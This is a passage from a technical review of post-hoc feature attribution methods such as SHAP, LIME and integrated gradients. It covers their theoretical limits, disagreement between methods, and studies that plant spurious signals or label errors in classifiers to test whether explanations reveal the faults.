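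Bilodeau and colleagues state the consequence in terms of a statistical test. The developer looks at the attribution and decides between two hypotheses, such as "the output rises with x" and "the output falls with x". Specificity is the chance of correctly keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance of correctly rejecting it when the second is true. Both are worst-case figures, which means that they have to hold for every model that fits the hypothesis. The theorem is

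specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

The example shows why. Suppose a developer who sees an attribution of 0.4 answers "falls" with probability r. That answer is right for model B and wrong for model A, so the developer is right with probability r on B (the sensitivity) and 1 − r on A (the specificity). These add up to 1 whatever r is, so the developer does no better than by flipping a coin, which gives 0.5 for each, or by always answering "rises", which gives a sensitivity of 0 and a specificity of 1.

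In the theorem, "no better than random guessing" means that no rule for reading the attributions is guaranteed to do better than a coin flip, unless the developer knows more about the model than the two assumptions provide. It doesn't mean that SHAP gives the wrong direction for half of all real models.

The same result holds when asking whether a feature has any local effect, which matters for spurious signals. A feature can have an attribution of zero whether the model ignores it near this input or responds to it strongly. Bilodeau and colleagues quote an example of the inference this puts in doubt. In a study of cancer trials, Liu and colleagues (2021) took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's overall survival result.

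The gradient is the slope at the input, so it predicts the effect of small enough changes to that input. How small they must be depends on how quickly the slope changes nearby, which the gradient alone doesn't show.

### Tests on trained networks

The models in the proof are artificial, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested networks trained on real data. They used five tabular datasets (the origin of wines, credit approvals, chess outcomes, the location of proteins in E. coli, and the age of abalone) and three image datasets (handwritten digits, clothing, and small colour photographs of objects). For each dataset, they trained ten networks that differed only in their random seed, and sampled 20 test examples.

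They established the correct answers by running the networks. For each example and feature, they made 20 copies of the input, moving that feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction and keeping everything else fixed. The outputs showed whether increasing the feature gave a higher average output than decreasing it, and whether the output varied more than in 80% of comparison cases. They then tried to predict these answers from the attributions, using the signed value for the direction and the absolute value for the strength of the variation. They repeated this with 40 thresholds and plotted the share of correct detections against the share of false alarms.

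SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all experiments. LIME, the gradient and SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the input) did much better on some tabular tasks but failed on others. On images, every method was close to chance. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that networks trained on tabular data are often fairly simple, so the slope at one point still describes the model's behaviour well some distance away. Changing the size of the neighbourhood gave similar results.

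SHAP's poor result on direction may come partly from how the test used its values. For a linear model, a feature's SHAP value is its coefficient times the difference between the feature's value and its average. Income can therefore get a negative attribution for an applicant with a below-average income, even though more income would raise the output. A developer who knows the average can correct for this by dividing the attribution by that difference. The experiments used the raw SHAP value, as Bilodeau and colleagues say earlier applied work had done. A method that described a linear model perfectly could therefore still have scored near chance.

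This would also help explain why integrated gradients generally did worse with the average input as its reference than with every feature set to its minimum. No value can be below the minimum, so for a linear model the sign of the attribution matches the direction of the feature's effect. The correction doesn't always work, though. In the opening example, x = 1 is above the baseline average of zero, so dividing by the distance leaves the attribution negative even though the output rises with x.

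The image tests treat each pixel as a separate feature and sample ten pixels at a time. They show that a pixel's attribution is little help in predicting the effect of changing that pixel. The tests don't cover whether a heat map can locate a larger object, such as a chest drain.

### Running the model repeatedly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a more direct approach, which is to decide exactly what question to answer and then run the model on enough altered inputs to answer it. They give a bound on how many inputs are needed to tell whether a feature has a local effect. They treat the model's current output as zero and let the feature increase by up to δ. The developer wants to detect whether the output rises by at least ε anywhere in that range. The bound assumes that moving the feature by a distance d changes the output by at most L·d, for some known rate L.

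The developer picks n values at random from the range, runs the model on each, and reports an effect if any output is above zero. If the output never rises, this procedure never gives a false alarm. If the output does reach ε somewhere, the limit on its rate of change keeps it above zero for a distance of ε/L on either side. A random value therefore has a chance of 2ε/(Lδ) of falling in that stretch, and the chance that at least one of n values does is

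sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

For L = 1, a feature change of up to 0.05 and an output rise of 0.01, each query has a 40% chance of success, so five queries detect the effect more than 90% of the time.

If p features can change together, the chance that a single query detects the effect falls to (2ε/(Lδ))^p, because every feature's value has to fall in the right stretch at once. For ten features, such as ten pixels covered by a watermark, 0.4 becomes 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 10,000. By the formula, detecting an effect 90% of the time then takes about 22,000 queries, which Bilodeau and colleagues round to 20,000. They also prove that no strategy of repeated queries avoids this exponential growth in the worst case.

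These figures are somewhat optimistic because the formula assumes that the whole stretch lies inside the range. If the output reaches ε only at the largest permitted change, half of the stretch falls outside the range for each feature. One feature then requires 11 random queries, and ten features require about 22 million.

With the same numbers, querying three evenly spaced values of one feature is certain to reveal the effect, because every point in the range is within 0.0084 of a queried value and the output can't fall from 0.01 to zero over that distance. These queries form an ICE curve. Keeping the same spacing takes a grid of 9 queries for two features and 3¹⁰ = 59,049 for ten.

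Ten separate ICE curves would need only 30 queries, but they would miss any effect that appears only when several features change together. For example, a network that responds to a watermark may not react to a change in any one of its pixels. A developer who already suspects the watermark doesn't need the grid and can test the suspicion by editing out the whole mark and running the model once. A search for any joint change that might matter still takes exponentially many queries.

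A developer often doesn't know L, the limit on how fast a model's output can change, and a narrow spike can fall between two points of an ICE curve. A model made of decision trees has no such limit because its output jumps, but it can jump only at the thresholds stored in the trees. To get the complete ICE curve for a feature, a developer can check one value between each pair of neighbouring thresholds, one beyond each end, and the thresholds themselves in case the model treats exact ties differently.

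### Explanations that narrow down the possible models

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2025) asks more broadly whether an explanation gives its reader any information about the model beyond the prediction itself. The paper starts with the set F of models that the reader considers possible. This set is much smaller for a reader who knows that the model is a decision tree with at most three levels than for one who knows only that it is a decision tree.

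Seeing the prediction f(x) leaves the models in F that return the same output for x. Seeing the explanation as well leaves only those that also have the same explanation. An explanation is informative if the second set is less complex than the first, where complexity is

R_n(F) = average of [ max over g in F of (1/n) · Σ_i σ_i · g(x_i) ]

The x_i are n random inputs, each σ_i is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the average is over both. The formula, known as Rademacher complexity, measures how well the best-matching model in the set can reproduce random labels. If the models consistent with the explanation can still match any random labels, the explanation hasn't restricted what the model might do on other inputs.

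An attribution can rule out some models without narrowing down how the model might behave. A decision tree is flat everywhere except at its thresholds, so its gradient is zero for practically every input. A gradient of zero at x rules out the trees that have a threshold exactly at x, but the remaining trees can still behave in as many ways as before. Faithfulness isn't enough either, because an explanation that only repeats the prediction describes the model correctly but adds no information.

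By this standard, common explanations fail when the set of possible models is large and succeed when it is suitably restricted:

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| gradient | any differentiable function | the model's slope and curvature are both bounded |
| SHAP with a marginal baseline | a decision tree of any depth | the tree's depth is limited |
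| a counterfactual example | a tree of any depth, or any continuous function | the tree's depth is limited, or the slope is bounded and the example comes with its exact output |

The gradient fails because a differentiable function's slope can change as soon as the input moves away from x. Limiting the slope alone doesn't help, since the function could still be a straight line with tiny wiggles, and the gradient at x might describe only a wiggle. Limiting the curvature, or how quickly the slope changes, keeps the gradient approximately right for some distance.

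SHAP runs the model on inputs far from x, but its values for x depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with x. A tree of unlimited depth can give each of the n random inputs a tiny leaf and return any output there, while leaving the SHAP values for x unchanged. Günther and colleagues prove this even for generalised additive models whose separate functions are deep trees. SHAP recovers each feature's contribution to such a model exactly, but the contribution at one value reveals little about the contribution at other values if the function can jump anywhere.

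A counterfactual example normally shows only that one other input gets a different prediction. It becomes informative for all of the models in the table if it is guaranteed to be the closest input that changes the prediction, because every input closer to x must then get the same prediction as x. The usual search methods find a close example without proving that it is the closest.

A guarantee over a region can make other explanations informative too. If the model's slope is bounded, a gradient is informative when it comes with a radius within which it changes only slowly. Anchors, a method that explains a prediction by a rule such as "income below a certain value and no previous loans", is informative for trees of any depth if every input that satisfies the rule gets the same prediction. If even 1% of those inputs are exceptions, the proof no longer works, because in a deep tree the exceptions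 could be wherever the reader checks.

### Replies to the negative results

Both sets of results are mostly about worst cases. They show that some model in a large class could have a given explanation and behave unexpectedly, but training may rarely produce such a model. Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't rule this out, so they tested trained networks. SHAP still did poorly on those networks, although the direction test used raw values, which leaves some doubt about how much information SHAP had lost.

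Günther and colleagues' definition also counts an explanation as informative if it reduces the complexity of the set at all, however slightly, so the positive results don't show that explanations are useful in practice. Models with limited curvature may still perform well, since other researchers have built accurate image classifiers with low curvature. But nobody has established how low the curvature must be before a gradient reliably predicts how the output changes for nearby inputs.

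Another objection is that a local explanation should account for one prediction and needn't reveal anything about the rest of the model. Günther and colleagues reply that the methods use the model's outputs elsewhere, so an explanation should narrow down how the model can behave there. The objection still has some force. An ICE curve would fail their definition for a deep tree with two or more continuous features, because the inputs on the curve form a single line and the tree's outputs away from that line could be anything. But the curve would show exactly how the output changes with that one feature, which may be all the developer wants to know.

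A ranking can also be useful as a list of suggestions. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats explanations as signals to use alongside other debugging and validation checks. If a developer tests each suggestion before acting on it, a wrong one wastes only a few runs of the model. With ten features, the developer can draw all ten ICE curves and doesn't need a ranking. With thousands of pixels or words, the developer has to choose what to test first, and even a mediocre ranking might save time. Whether it beats a random order depends on the question. SHAP came close to random guessing in Bilodeau's tests of small changes, but the marginal attributions in Chen and colleagues' loan example worked well for choosing which features to set to their averages, which is much closer to what SHAP measures.

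Günther and colleagues are firmer about uses where people have to rely on the explanation itself. They find it hard to see how current local methods could suit audits, regulation or high-risk applications, unless the developer can show that the model is simple or that its explanations are stable around the input. They stress that their results don't depend on anyone trying to deceive. A developer debugging their own model has the same problem, and collecting many uninformative explanations wouldn't solve it. People can also deliberately build models that mislead attribution methods.

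### When two methods disagree

Developers often try several attribution methods on the same prediction. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used such methods. 22 almost always used more than one, and 21 had often seen them disagree. Almost all thought the numbers couldn't be compared directly, because a LIME coefficient and a Shapley value measure different things. They considered methods to disagree when they picked out different top features, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs. One recalled a rejected loan application where bankruptcy counted towards the rejection in one explanation and against it in another.

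Krishna and colleagues turned these descriptions into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. Three stricter versions also require a feature to have the same rank, the same sign or both. The other two measures compare how the explanations order a chosen set of features. One is a rank correlation, which is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse. The other counts the pairs of features that both explanations put in the same order.

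They applied the measures to LIME, KernelSHAP (the sampling version of SHAP) and four gradient-based methods. One dataset described criminal defendants by seven features and labelled them as having a high or low risk of reoffending. For a neural network trained on it, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation on several inputs, meaning that features ranked high by one method tended to be ranked low by the other. Feature agreement looked better, but with seven features and k = 5, two random choices of five features would share 3.6 on average.

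Disagreement was generally stronger on a credit dataset with 20 features. It was at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression, a simpler type of model. For a network that classified news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. On images, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of about 0.90 when they scored the same large patches, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

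Much of this disagreement arises without any method making a mistake. In the three-feature formula used earlier, the gradient gave x3 a value of zero and SHAP gave it the same value as x2, and both were right by their own definitions. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) shows that eight popular methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP and integrated gradients, all approximate the model locally but differ in which altered inputs they use and how they measure the quality of the approximation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* traces many disagreements to differences in baselines, altered inputs and other choices, and argues that the question of which explanation is correct is usually ill-posed. It recommends reporting those choices with the attributions.

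Some of the difference may simply be noise. LIME and KernelSHAP both rely on random samples, so running either one twice on the same input gives slightly different numbers. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) explains the same 120 test cases with both methods, using several random seeds, to measure how much the attributions move when nothing else has changed. A difference smaller than that movement isn't evidence of anything. A developer can make the same check by rerunning each method a few times before comparing them. (Krishna and colleagues reduced this noise by using very large samples, so it probably doesn't explain much of the disagreement they found.)

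Explanations can also differ because the models do. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compares models that make the same predictions, explains them all with SHAP, and links the differences in their attributions to the type of model. Such differences may be faithful to each model. If two features carry the same information, one model can use the first and another the second, and their predictions will match on ordinary data. A developer investigating an error therefore has to explain the model that made it, because an equally accurate replacement may depend on other features.

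The same caution applies to making the methods agree. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* proposes training models so that explanation methods disagree less, with a setting that controls how much less. This may suit a team about to train a new model, but it can't resolve a disagreement about an error an existing model has made.

*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) points out that agreement between attribution methods doesn't prove they are faithful to the model. Two methods that use the same baseline can miss the same behaviour. In the opening example, SHAP and integrated gradients both give exactly −1/3, but a developer who took this as confirmation that raising x lowers the output would be wrong.

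When Krishna and colleagues showed people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on, there was often no consensus. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to decide. They chose KernelSHAP in two-thirds of the disagreements that involved it. The participants had only the explanations, but a developer with access to the model can test a specific change to the input instead of choosing between methods. In the loan example, they could remove only the bankruptcy from the application and rerun the model. If the risk score falls, the bankruptcy was raising it relative to a record without one, whatever sign an attribution method gave the bankruptcy.

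## Faults planted on purpose: which ones the explanations revealed

Researchers can judge whether an explanation revealed the cause of an error only if they know the cause. Nobody knows the cause of most real errors, so researchers plant faults in models on purpose. They might paste the same hospital tag onto every X-ray of one class, or mislabel some of the training images. They then know what a good explanation should reveal.

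A model may not learn a fault planted in its training data, so researchers first have to confirm, usually by changing inputs, that its predictions depend on the planted signal. They also need a model without the fault for comparison. If the heat maps are bright around the tag for every model, a developer can't use them to identify which models rely on it. People can also overlook a correct explanation, as they did for most of the defects that Kaur and colleagues built into the census data.

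### Snow behind the wolves, and two swapped operating rooms

Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier on only 20 photographs to tell wolves from huskies, choosing them so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal.

They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight were correct. In the other two, the classifier misclassified a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. The students answered questions about the classifier, saw LIME explanations of the same ten predictions, and answered again.

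| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| trusted the classifier to work in the real world | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| mentioned snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This is a large change, but the test favoured LIME. Snow is easy to see and to name, and the two wrong predictions hinted at it so strongly that 12 students suspected snow without any explanation. No comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so part of the improvement may have come from the second look.

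In the same paper, Ribeiro and colleagues also tested a planted fault with a simulated user instead of people. They added ten meaningless features to a set of product reviews. In the training and validation data, each feature appeared in 10% of the reviews of one class and 20% of the other, so it helped to predict the label. In the test data, it appeared equally often in both. The team then trained pairs of classifiers whose validation accuracies differed by at most 0.1 percentage points but whose test accuracies differed by at least 5. The simulated user saw only explanations from the validation data, distrusted any artificial feature that appeared in them, and chose the classifier that depended less on such features. LIME's explanations led to the better classifier more often than those from a simpler method that removes the most influential words one by one. However, the simulated user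 recognised every artificial feature, which a real person might not.

In *Explainable AI for Trees*, the researchers swapped the codes of two operating rooms partway through a set of hospital records, then attributed the model's loss to its features over time. The swap showed up in the attribution to the room code. A fault like this can easily go unnoticed in a model's average error because it affects only the operations in two rooms, but attributing the loss separates the room code's contribution from that of the other features. A developer can see from the attribution which column to check and from what date, but would still have to look at the records to find out that someone had swapped the codes.

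### Birds on sky and dogs on bamboo

Both of these faults involved a feature that people could easily name. Adebayo and colleagues (2020) planted several kinds of fault to test which ones attribution methods can reveal.

For the first, they trained a small network to tell birds from dogs after pasting every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. When they then gave the network backgrounds with no animal, it still returned the matching class 97% of the time, so it had clearly learned to classify by background.

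The team computed heat maps with 15 attribution methods and compared them with a mask marking where the attributions should be. For the comparison, they used the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. As a rule of thumb, they treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. They used two masks:

| Mask | Similarity across the 15 methods |
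|---|---|
| ideal: equal weight everywhere on the background, none on the animal | 0.06 to 0.70 |
| relaxed: the ideal mask, weighted by the method's own map of the background without an animal | 0.78 to 0.98 |

The second row looks much better, but part of the relaxed mask comes from the method under test. A high score there means that the map of the background changed little when an animal was added and the animal got little weight. The choice of mask can greatly change a method's ranking. VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies over noisy copies of an image, had the highest similarity to the relaxed mask (0.98) and nearly the lowest to the ideal one (0.075). Thirteen of the 15 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 on the ideal mask, far above a random map, which scored almost zero.

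The ideal mask may also be too strict. The test with empty backgrounds shows that the background was enough for a prediction, but not that the network ignored the animals. If the network used both, a faithful map should give the animal some weight. The results support the modest conclusion that most of these methods highlight a planted background.

### Faults that hardly changed the maps

Wrong training labels were harder to detect. Adebayo and colleagues reversed the labels of 10% of the training images. For an affected image, they compared the map from a network trained with the wrong label to the map from the same kind of network trained with the right one. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for all the methods, so a developer could hardly tell from the map that the label was wrong.

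The maps may still have been faithful. A map shows which parts of an image the output depends on, and a network can depend on a dog's head whether it has learned to call the animal a dog or a bird. One wrong label among thousands may also barely change the network.

A method that scores training examples is better suited to this fault. In a small trial with 50 mislabelled images, the team ranked the training images by how strongly each one affected the network's loss on that image. A developer working down the list would have had to check 11% of the training set on average to find a given mislabelled image, compared with about half in a random order.

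For the third fault, the team replaced the learned weights of VGG-16, a large image classifier, with random ones, starting at the output and working back one layer at a time. Most methods gave different maps as more layers became random. But guided backpropagation and several related methods, which change the rules for passing the gradient back through the network, gave nearly the same maps as before when the upper layers were random.

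A developer would notice this fault without a heat map, because accuracy would collapse. But the test shows what those maps leave out. If replacing the upper layers hardly changes a map, the map can't reflect what those layers had learned.

The last fault was an input unlike the training data. Adebayo and colleagues gave pictures of clothing to networks trained to classify handwritten digits, birds and dogs, or everyday objects, and compared the resulting maps with those from a network trained on clothing. With the plain gradient, the maps from the digit and clothing networks had a similarity of 0.70, but their pixel rankings were almost unrelated (a rank correlation of 0.001). A person sees the general shape and not the ranking, so the map of a shoe could look reasonable even though the network had never learned anything about shoes.

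### Testers who judged by the predictions

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. More than 80% had some experience with machine learning. For each classifier, the participants saw photographs, its predictions and heat maps from one of three methods, then rated how strongly they would recommend selling it, on a scale from 1 to 5.

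The participants firmly rejected a classifier trained on random labels and one with random weights in its last layer. They also rejected a classifier tested on breeds it hadn't learned. In each case, they mainly cited the classifier's wrong predictions as their reason and seldom mentioned the explanation maps.

The classifier that relied on backgrounds was the only one where they really needed the maps. The test photographs had the same planted backgrounds as the training data, so its predictions would mostly have looked correct. The average ratings were:

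| Classifier | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| sound | 3.88 | 3.77 | 2.81 |
| relies on the background | 2.35 | 1.98 | 3.05 |

People rated the defective classifier more than 1.5 points lower than the sound one when they saw gradient or SmoothGrad maps, but slightly higher when they saw integrated gradients. For all three methods, most participants said that the defective classifier's maps didn't highlight what they had expected, yet some still recommended it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people were uncertain and that a method that can reveal a spurious signal may still not lead to reliable decisions. That seems right, although the ratings show that two of the three methods helped.

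The task may have encouraged people to rely on the predictions, because anyone who knows dogs can tell a pug from a beagle. Most people could not check a bone-age prediction from an X-ray, so they might pay more attention to the maps, but they would also be less able to judge whether the maps made sense.

### A tag, a stripe and a blur

In the bird and dog experiment, the researchers knew the background was the problem and compared the maps with a mask of it. Developers usually don't know where to look, so *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested what explanations reveal when nobody has identified the spurious signal.

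They used hand X-rays for estimating bone age, knee X-rays for grading arthritis, and photographs of dogs. In each dataset, they added one of three signals to the training images of a single class: a small text tag, a pair of vertical stripes, or a blur over the background. On the hand X-rays, for example, the tag "MGH", a hospital's initials, marked the images of children who had not reached puberty.

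To confirm that a model relied on the signal, they used a spurious score. For a signal that goes with class j, it is

spurious score = P( f(x with the signal) = j, given that f(x) ≠ j )

Here x is an image without the signal. If the model puts 200 such X-rays in classes other than j, and adding the tag moves 180 of them to class j, the score is 0.9. The team counted a model as defective if its score was above 0.85 for one of the signals, and as sound if its score was below 0.1 for every signal and every class.

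The spurious score is a what-if perturbation repeated over many images. The researchers used it as the ground truth for judging the other explanations. A developer who suspects a tag can run the same test without computing any attributions.

The team then took three measurements using the structural similarity index. The ranges below cover the gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients on all three datasets.

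| Measure | Maps compared | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| known signal | the defective model's map of an image with the signal, and a mask of the signal | 0.47 to 0.79 | 0.13 to 0.31 |
| cause for concern | the defective and the sound model's maps of an image without the signal | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.22 to 0.38 |
| false alarm | the defective and the sound model's maps of an image with the signal | 0.45 to 0.68 | 0.33 to 0.56 |

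The values in the first row should be high. They are moderate to high for the tag and similar for the stripes, but the maps largely failed to highlight the blur, even on images that contained it. A blur has no outline and covers a large area, so a person might not recognise it even from a map that did give it weight.

The second row covers a developer who has only ordinary images. A high value would mean that the defective model's maps look like a sound model's and give no warning. The values are fairly low, so the maps did differ. Adebayo and colleagues still conclude that the maps don't alert anyone to an unknown signal. One reason to agree is that a developer normally has only one model and can't make the comparison. Two sound networks trained from different random starting weights would also produce somewhat different maps, and without a figure for that difference, it's hard to say how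 much of the gap comes from the fault.

### Maps that highlight a tag the model ignores

A sound model's map should give the tag little weight, because adding the tag rarely changes its predictions. The study checked this by comparing both models' maps with the mask of the tag. For the plain gradient, the similarities were:

| Dataset | Defective model | Sound model |
|---|---|---|
| hand X-rays | 0.65 | 0.56 |
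| knee X-rays | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| dogs | 0.71 | 0.76 |

On the dog photographs, the map from the model without the planted fault matched the tag better than the defective model's map. Anyone who took a highlighted tag as proof of a fault would have rejected both models. The models without the fault may have responded slightly to the tag, since the cut-off allowed the tag to change up to a tenth of their predictions, but this can't explain why their maps resembled the mask so closely.

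Guided backpropagation's maps were the most similar to the tag in the defective models, scoring 0.76 to 0.88, but they also scored 0.61 to 0.81 in the sound models. The maps had barely changed in the earlier test with random upper layers, so the method probably highlights a conspicuous tag in most networks, regardless of how they use the tag.

Because of such false alarms, a developer should compute maps for a model known to be sound, if one is available, before drawing conclusions from a bright area.

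The 2022 study also covered two explanation methods that aren't attributions. One, TCAV, tests whether a network's output depends on a concept that the user defines with example images, such as pictures with a hospital tag. It detected the tag and the stripes, missed the blur, and gave fewer false alarms than the heat maps. But the user has to think of the concept first. When the team tested only medical concepts, such as the parts of the hand a radiologist would inspect, the scores of defective and sound models were too similar to tell apart. Using automatically generated image segments as the concepts didn't solve this problem, because the software separated out the tag in only 25% of the examples and failed with the stripes and the blur.

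The other method ranks the training images by their influence on a prediction. When the test image had a tag, a defective model's list contained more tagged images, which is a useful clue. But the clue appears only if the developer happens to choose a tagged image to explain.

### Two hundred people, half of them told what to look for

The 2022 study repeated the quality-tester task with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. One group learned in advance that the models might rely on spurious signals, and the other group didn't. Each person saw the predictions with one kind of explanation or with none. The median ratings, again from 1 to 5, were:

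| Explanation | Sound model, not told | Sound model, told | Defective model, not told | Defective model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| none | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

No explanation led people who weren't told about spurious signals to clearly reject the defective model. Even among people who were told, only those who used TCAV gave it a median rating below 3.

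The explanations helped somewhat. Without one, people gave the defective model a median rating of 4, so they would probably have recommended it. With any of the three explanations, the median was 3 or lower. For the influential training images, this may just reflect general doubt, because people also gave the sound model a 3. SmoothGrad users rated the defective model lower than the sound one, but their rating was still neutral, which wouldn't stop a company from selling the model.

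Adebayo and colleagues recommend using attributions to confirm a specific suspicion about a visible signal. The developer should choose inputs that contain the signal and compute the attribution for the class associated with it. An attribution for a different class, or for an input without the signal, may miss the model's dependence on it.

### A classifier that could read the maps

A reply from the same year, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues, 2022), states in its title that *some* post-hoc explanations *may* be effective for this purpose. It tested whether explanations contain evidence of a spurious signal, even if people can't see it. It used a second classifier in place of the human reader. The classifier received one explanation at a time and had to decide whether the explanation came from a defective or a sound model.

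For each planted signal, they trained 100 defective and 100 sound models from different random starting weights. They trained the second classifier on the explanations of 70 models of each kind and tested it on the other 30 of each kind, using images it hadn't seen. Its accuracy on this test is the Explainer Divergence Score. Guessing would score 50%, and a classifier that had only memorised the quirks of particular models would fail.

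The idea comes from information theory. If the second classifier were as good as possible, its average loss in bits would be

loss = 1 − D(explanations of defective models, explanations of sound models)

where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how different two distributions are. It is 0 if both kinds of model produce the same range of explanations, which leaves the classifier guessing, and 1 if their explanations never overlap. In practice, the classifiers weren't good enough for the loss to be a reliable estimate of D, so Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead.

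They used two datasets of simple computer-generated shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes. The heat maps came from integrated gradients.

| Planted signal | Accuracy on dSprites | Accuracy on 3dshapes |
|---|---|---|
| small square in a corner | 80% | 100% |
| vertical stripe | 83% | 99.6% |
| noise over the whole image | 72% | 99% |

So the heat maps did contain information about the fault, even for noise with no location a person could point to. Rankings of influential training images did better than the heat maps on dSprites, at 80% to 89%, but worse on 3dshapes, at 68% to 87%.

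Cardozo and colleagues drew artificial maps by hand to see what perfect maps would achieve. For a sound model, these put all the weight on the shape. For a defective model, they put it all on the stripe or, if an image from the class that normally had the stripe lacked it, on the place where it would have been. The second classifier reached only 82% with these maps, because both models had identical maps for images without a stripe from another class, and it had to guess. With real maps on 3dshapes, it was almost always right about those images too. People saw no obvious difference in these real maps, so the classifier must have used traces that the fault had left in the network's general behaviour.

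Cardozo and colleagues also criticise the three similarity measures in the 2022 study. In their tests, heat maps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the known-signal measure, against 1.000 for the perfect maps. Their classifier, by contrast, scored 51% on the noise and 82% on the perfect maps. (Pairs of random images had scored almost zero in Adebayo's own check, so the result probably depends on how the noise is scaled. This is another reason for caution about the similarity scores.)

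The two studies are compatible. People couldn't detect an unknown signal from the explanations, but a classifier could detect a fault from them after training on 70 models with exactly that fault. A developer with one suspicious model and no idea what is wrong has no such training set, and if they knew which fault to plant in 70 models, they would already know what to test. The published comparison with guessing also doesn't show whether the heat maps added anything to the models' predicted probabilities, so it would be useful to know how well a classifier could do with the probabilities alone.

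### Information that would change a decision

The gap between what an explanation contains and what people get out of it is central to *Explanations are a Means to an End*, the 2025 proposal that treats debugging as a decision problem. It values an explanation by how much it improves a decision. The calculation starts with an ideal agent who knows all the relevant probabilities and always picks the action with the best expected payoff. For a signal V, which could be a patient's data or a heat map, this agent's expected payoff is

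R(V) = average over v of [ max over actions a of the expected payoff of a, given V = v ]

The value of the signal is R(V) minus the payoff of the best action for someone who has no signal.

In the paper's example, a doctor decides whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy has a payoff of 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and doing nothing has a payoff of 0.5. The ideal doctor orders a biopsy when the probability of disease is above 50%. With hospital records and chest X-rays, the patient's data raised the payoff by about 0.12, or roughly 25%.

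The same payoffs show why false alarms matter so much in debugging. In this invented case, a developer decides whether to retrain a model that might rely on a tag. Retraining has a payoff of 1 if the model does rely on it and 0 if it doesn't, and leaving the model alone has a payoff of 0.5. Suppose that 20% of such models rely on the tag, and that a heat map highlights it in 90% of the defective models and 60% of the sound ones. After seeing a bright tag, the developer should put the probability of a fault at

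0.18 / (0.18 + 0.48) ≈ 27%

A bright tag raises the probability that the model is defective above 20%, but not to 50%, so the developer should leave the model alone whether or not the tag is bright. The map therefore has no value for this decision, even though it catches 90% of the faults. Now suppose the developer adds the tag to some images and reruns the model. Suppose also that this test is positive for 95% of defective models and 5% of sound ones. A positive result raises the probability of a defect from 20% to about 83%, so the developer should retrain. The test raises the expected payoff from 0.5 to 0.575, and perfect knowledge would raise it only to 0.6.

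The paper distinguishes three values:

- The theoretic value is the most that an ideal agent could gain from the available information.
- The human-complementary value is the part of that gain which people don't already achieve without the explanation.
- The behavioural value is how much people's decisions actually improve when they receive the explanation.

An ideal agent that already has the input and the prediction gains nothing from an explanation computed from them. Explanations can therefore help only because real people don't extract everything from the data. In the medical example, LIME and SHAP explanations on their own carried less information about the disease than the most similar past patient did, and all three carried much less than the patient's full data.

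By these definitions, Cardozo's classifier measures something close to the information in an explanation, and Adebayo's studies of testers measure something closer to its behavioural value. If an explanation scored high on information but low on behavioural value, that would suggest improving how it is presented. Better presentation won't help if the explanation contains little information that could change the decision. The paper cites an analysis of 370 studies of people making decisions with AI assistance, which found that explanations didn't significantly improve the decisions.

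A developer can easily define the payoff for a planted fault because the correct repair is known. For a real error, they also have to estimate how common each kind of fault is, and the result can depend heavily on that estimate. If half of the models in the invented case relied on the tag, a bright tag would raise the probability that a model relied on it to 60%, and the map would then have some value.

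### Scoring explanations by the repair

The most direct test is to let someone repair the model and measure whether it improves. Ribeiro and colleagues did this in 2016 with a text classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism. It was 94.0% accurate on test posts from the same source but only 57.3% accurate on web pages about the same subjects, because it relied on features such as message headers and authors' names. Online workers with no training in machine learning looked at LIME explanations and marked words that the classifier shouldn't use. The team deleted those words, retrained the classifier and showed the new explanations to other workers. After three rounds, accuracy on the web pages had clearly improved. The three rounds took just under 11 minutes of work in total for each final classifier.

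The experiment compared two ways of choosing which posts to explain, but it had no group of workers who marked words without seeing explanations. Someone who read through the classifier's vocabulary might also have deleted the names and headers.

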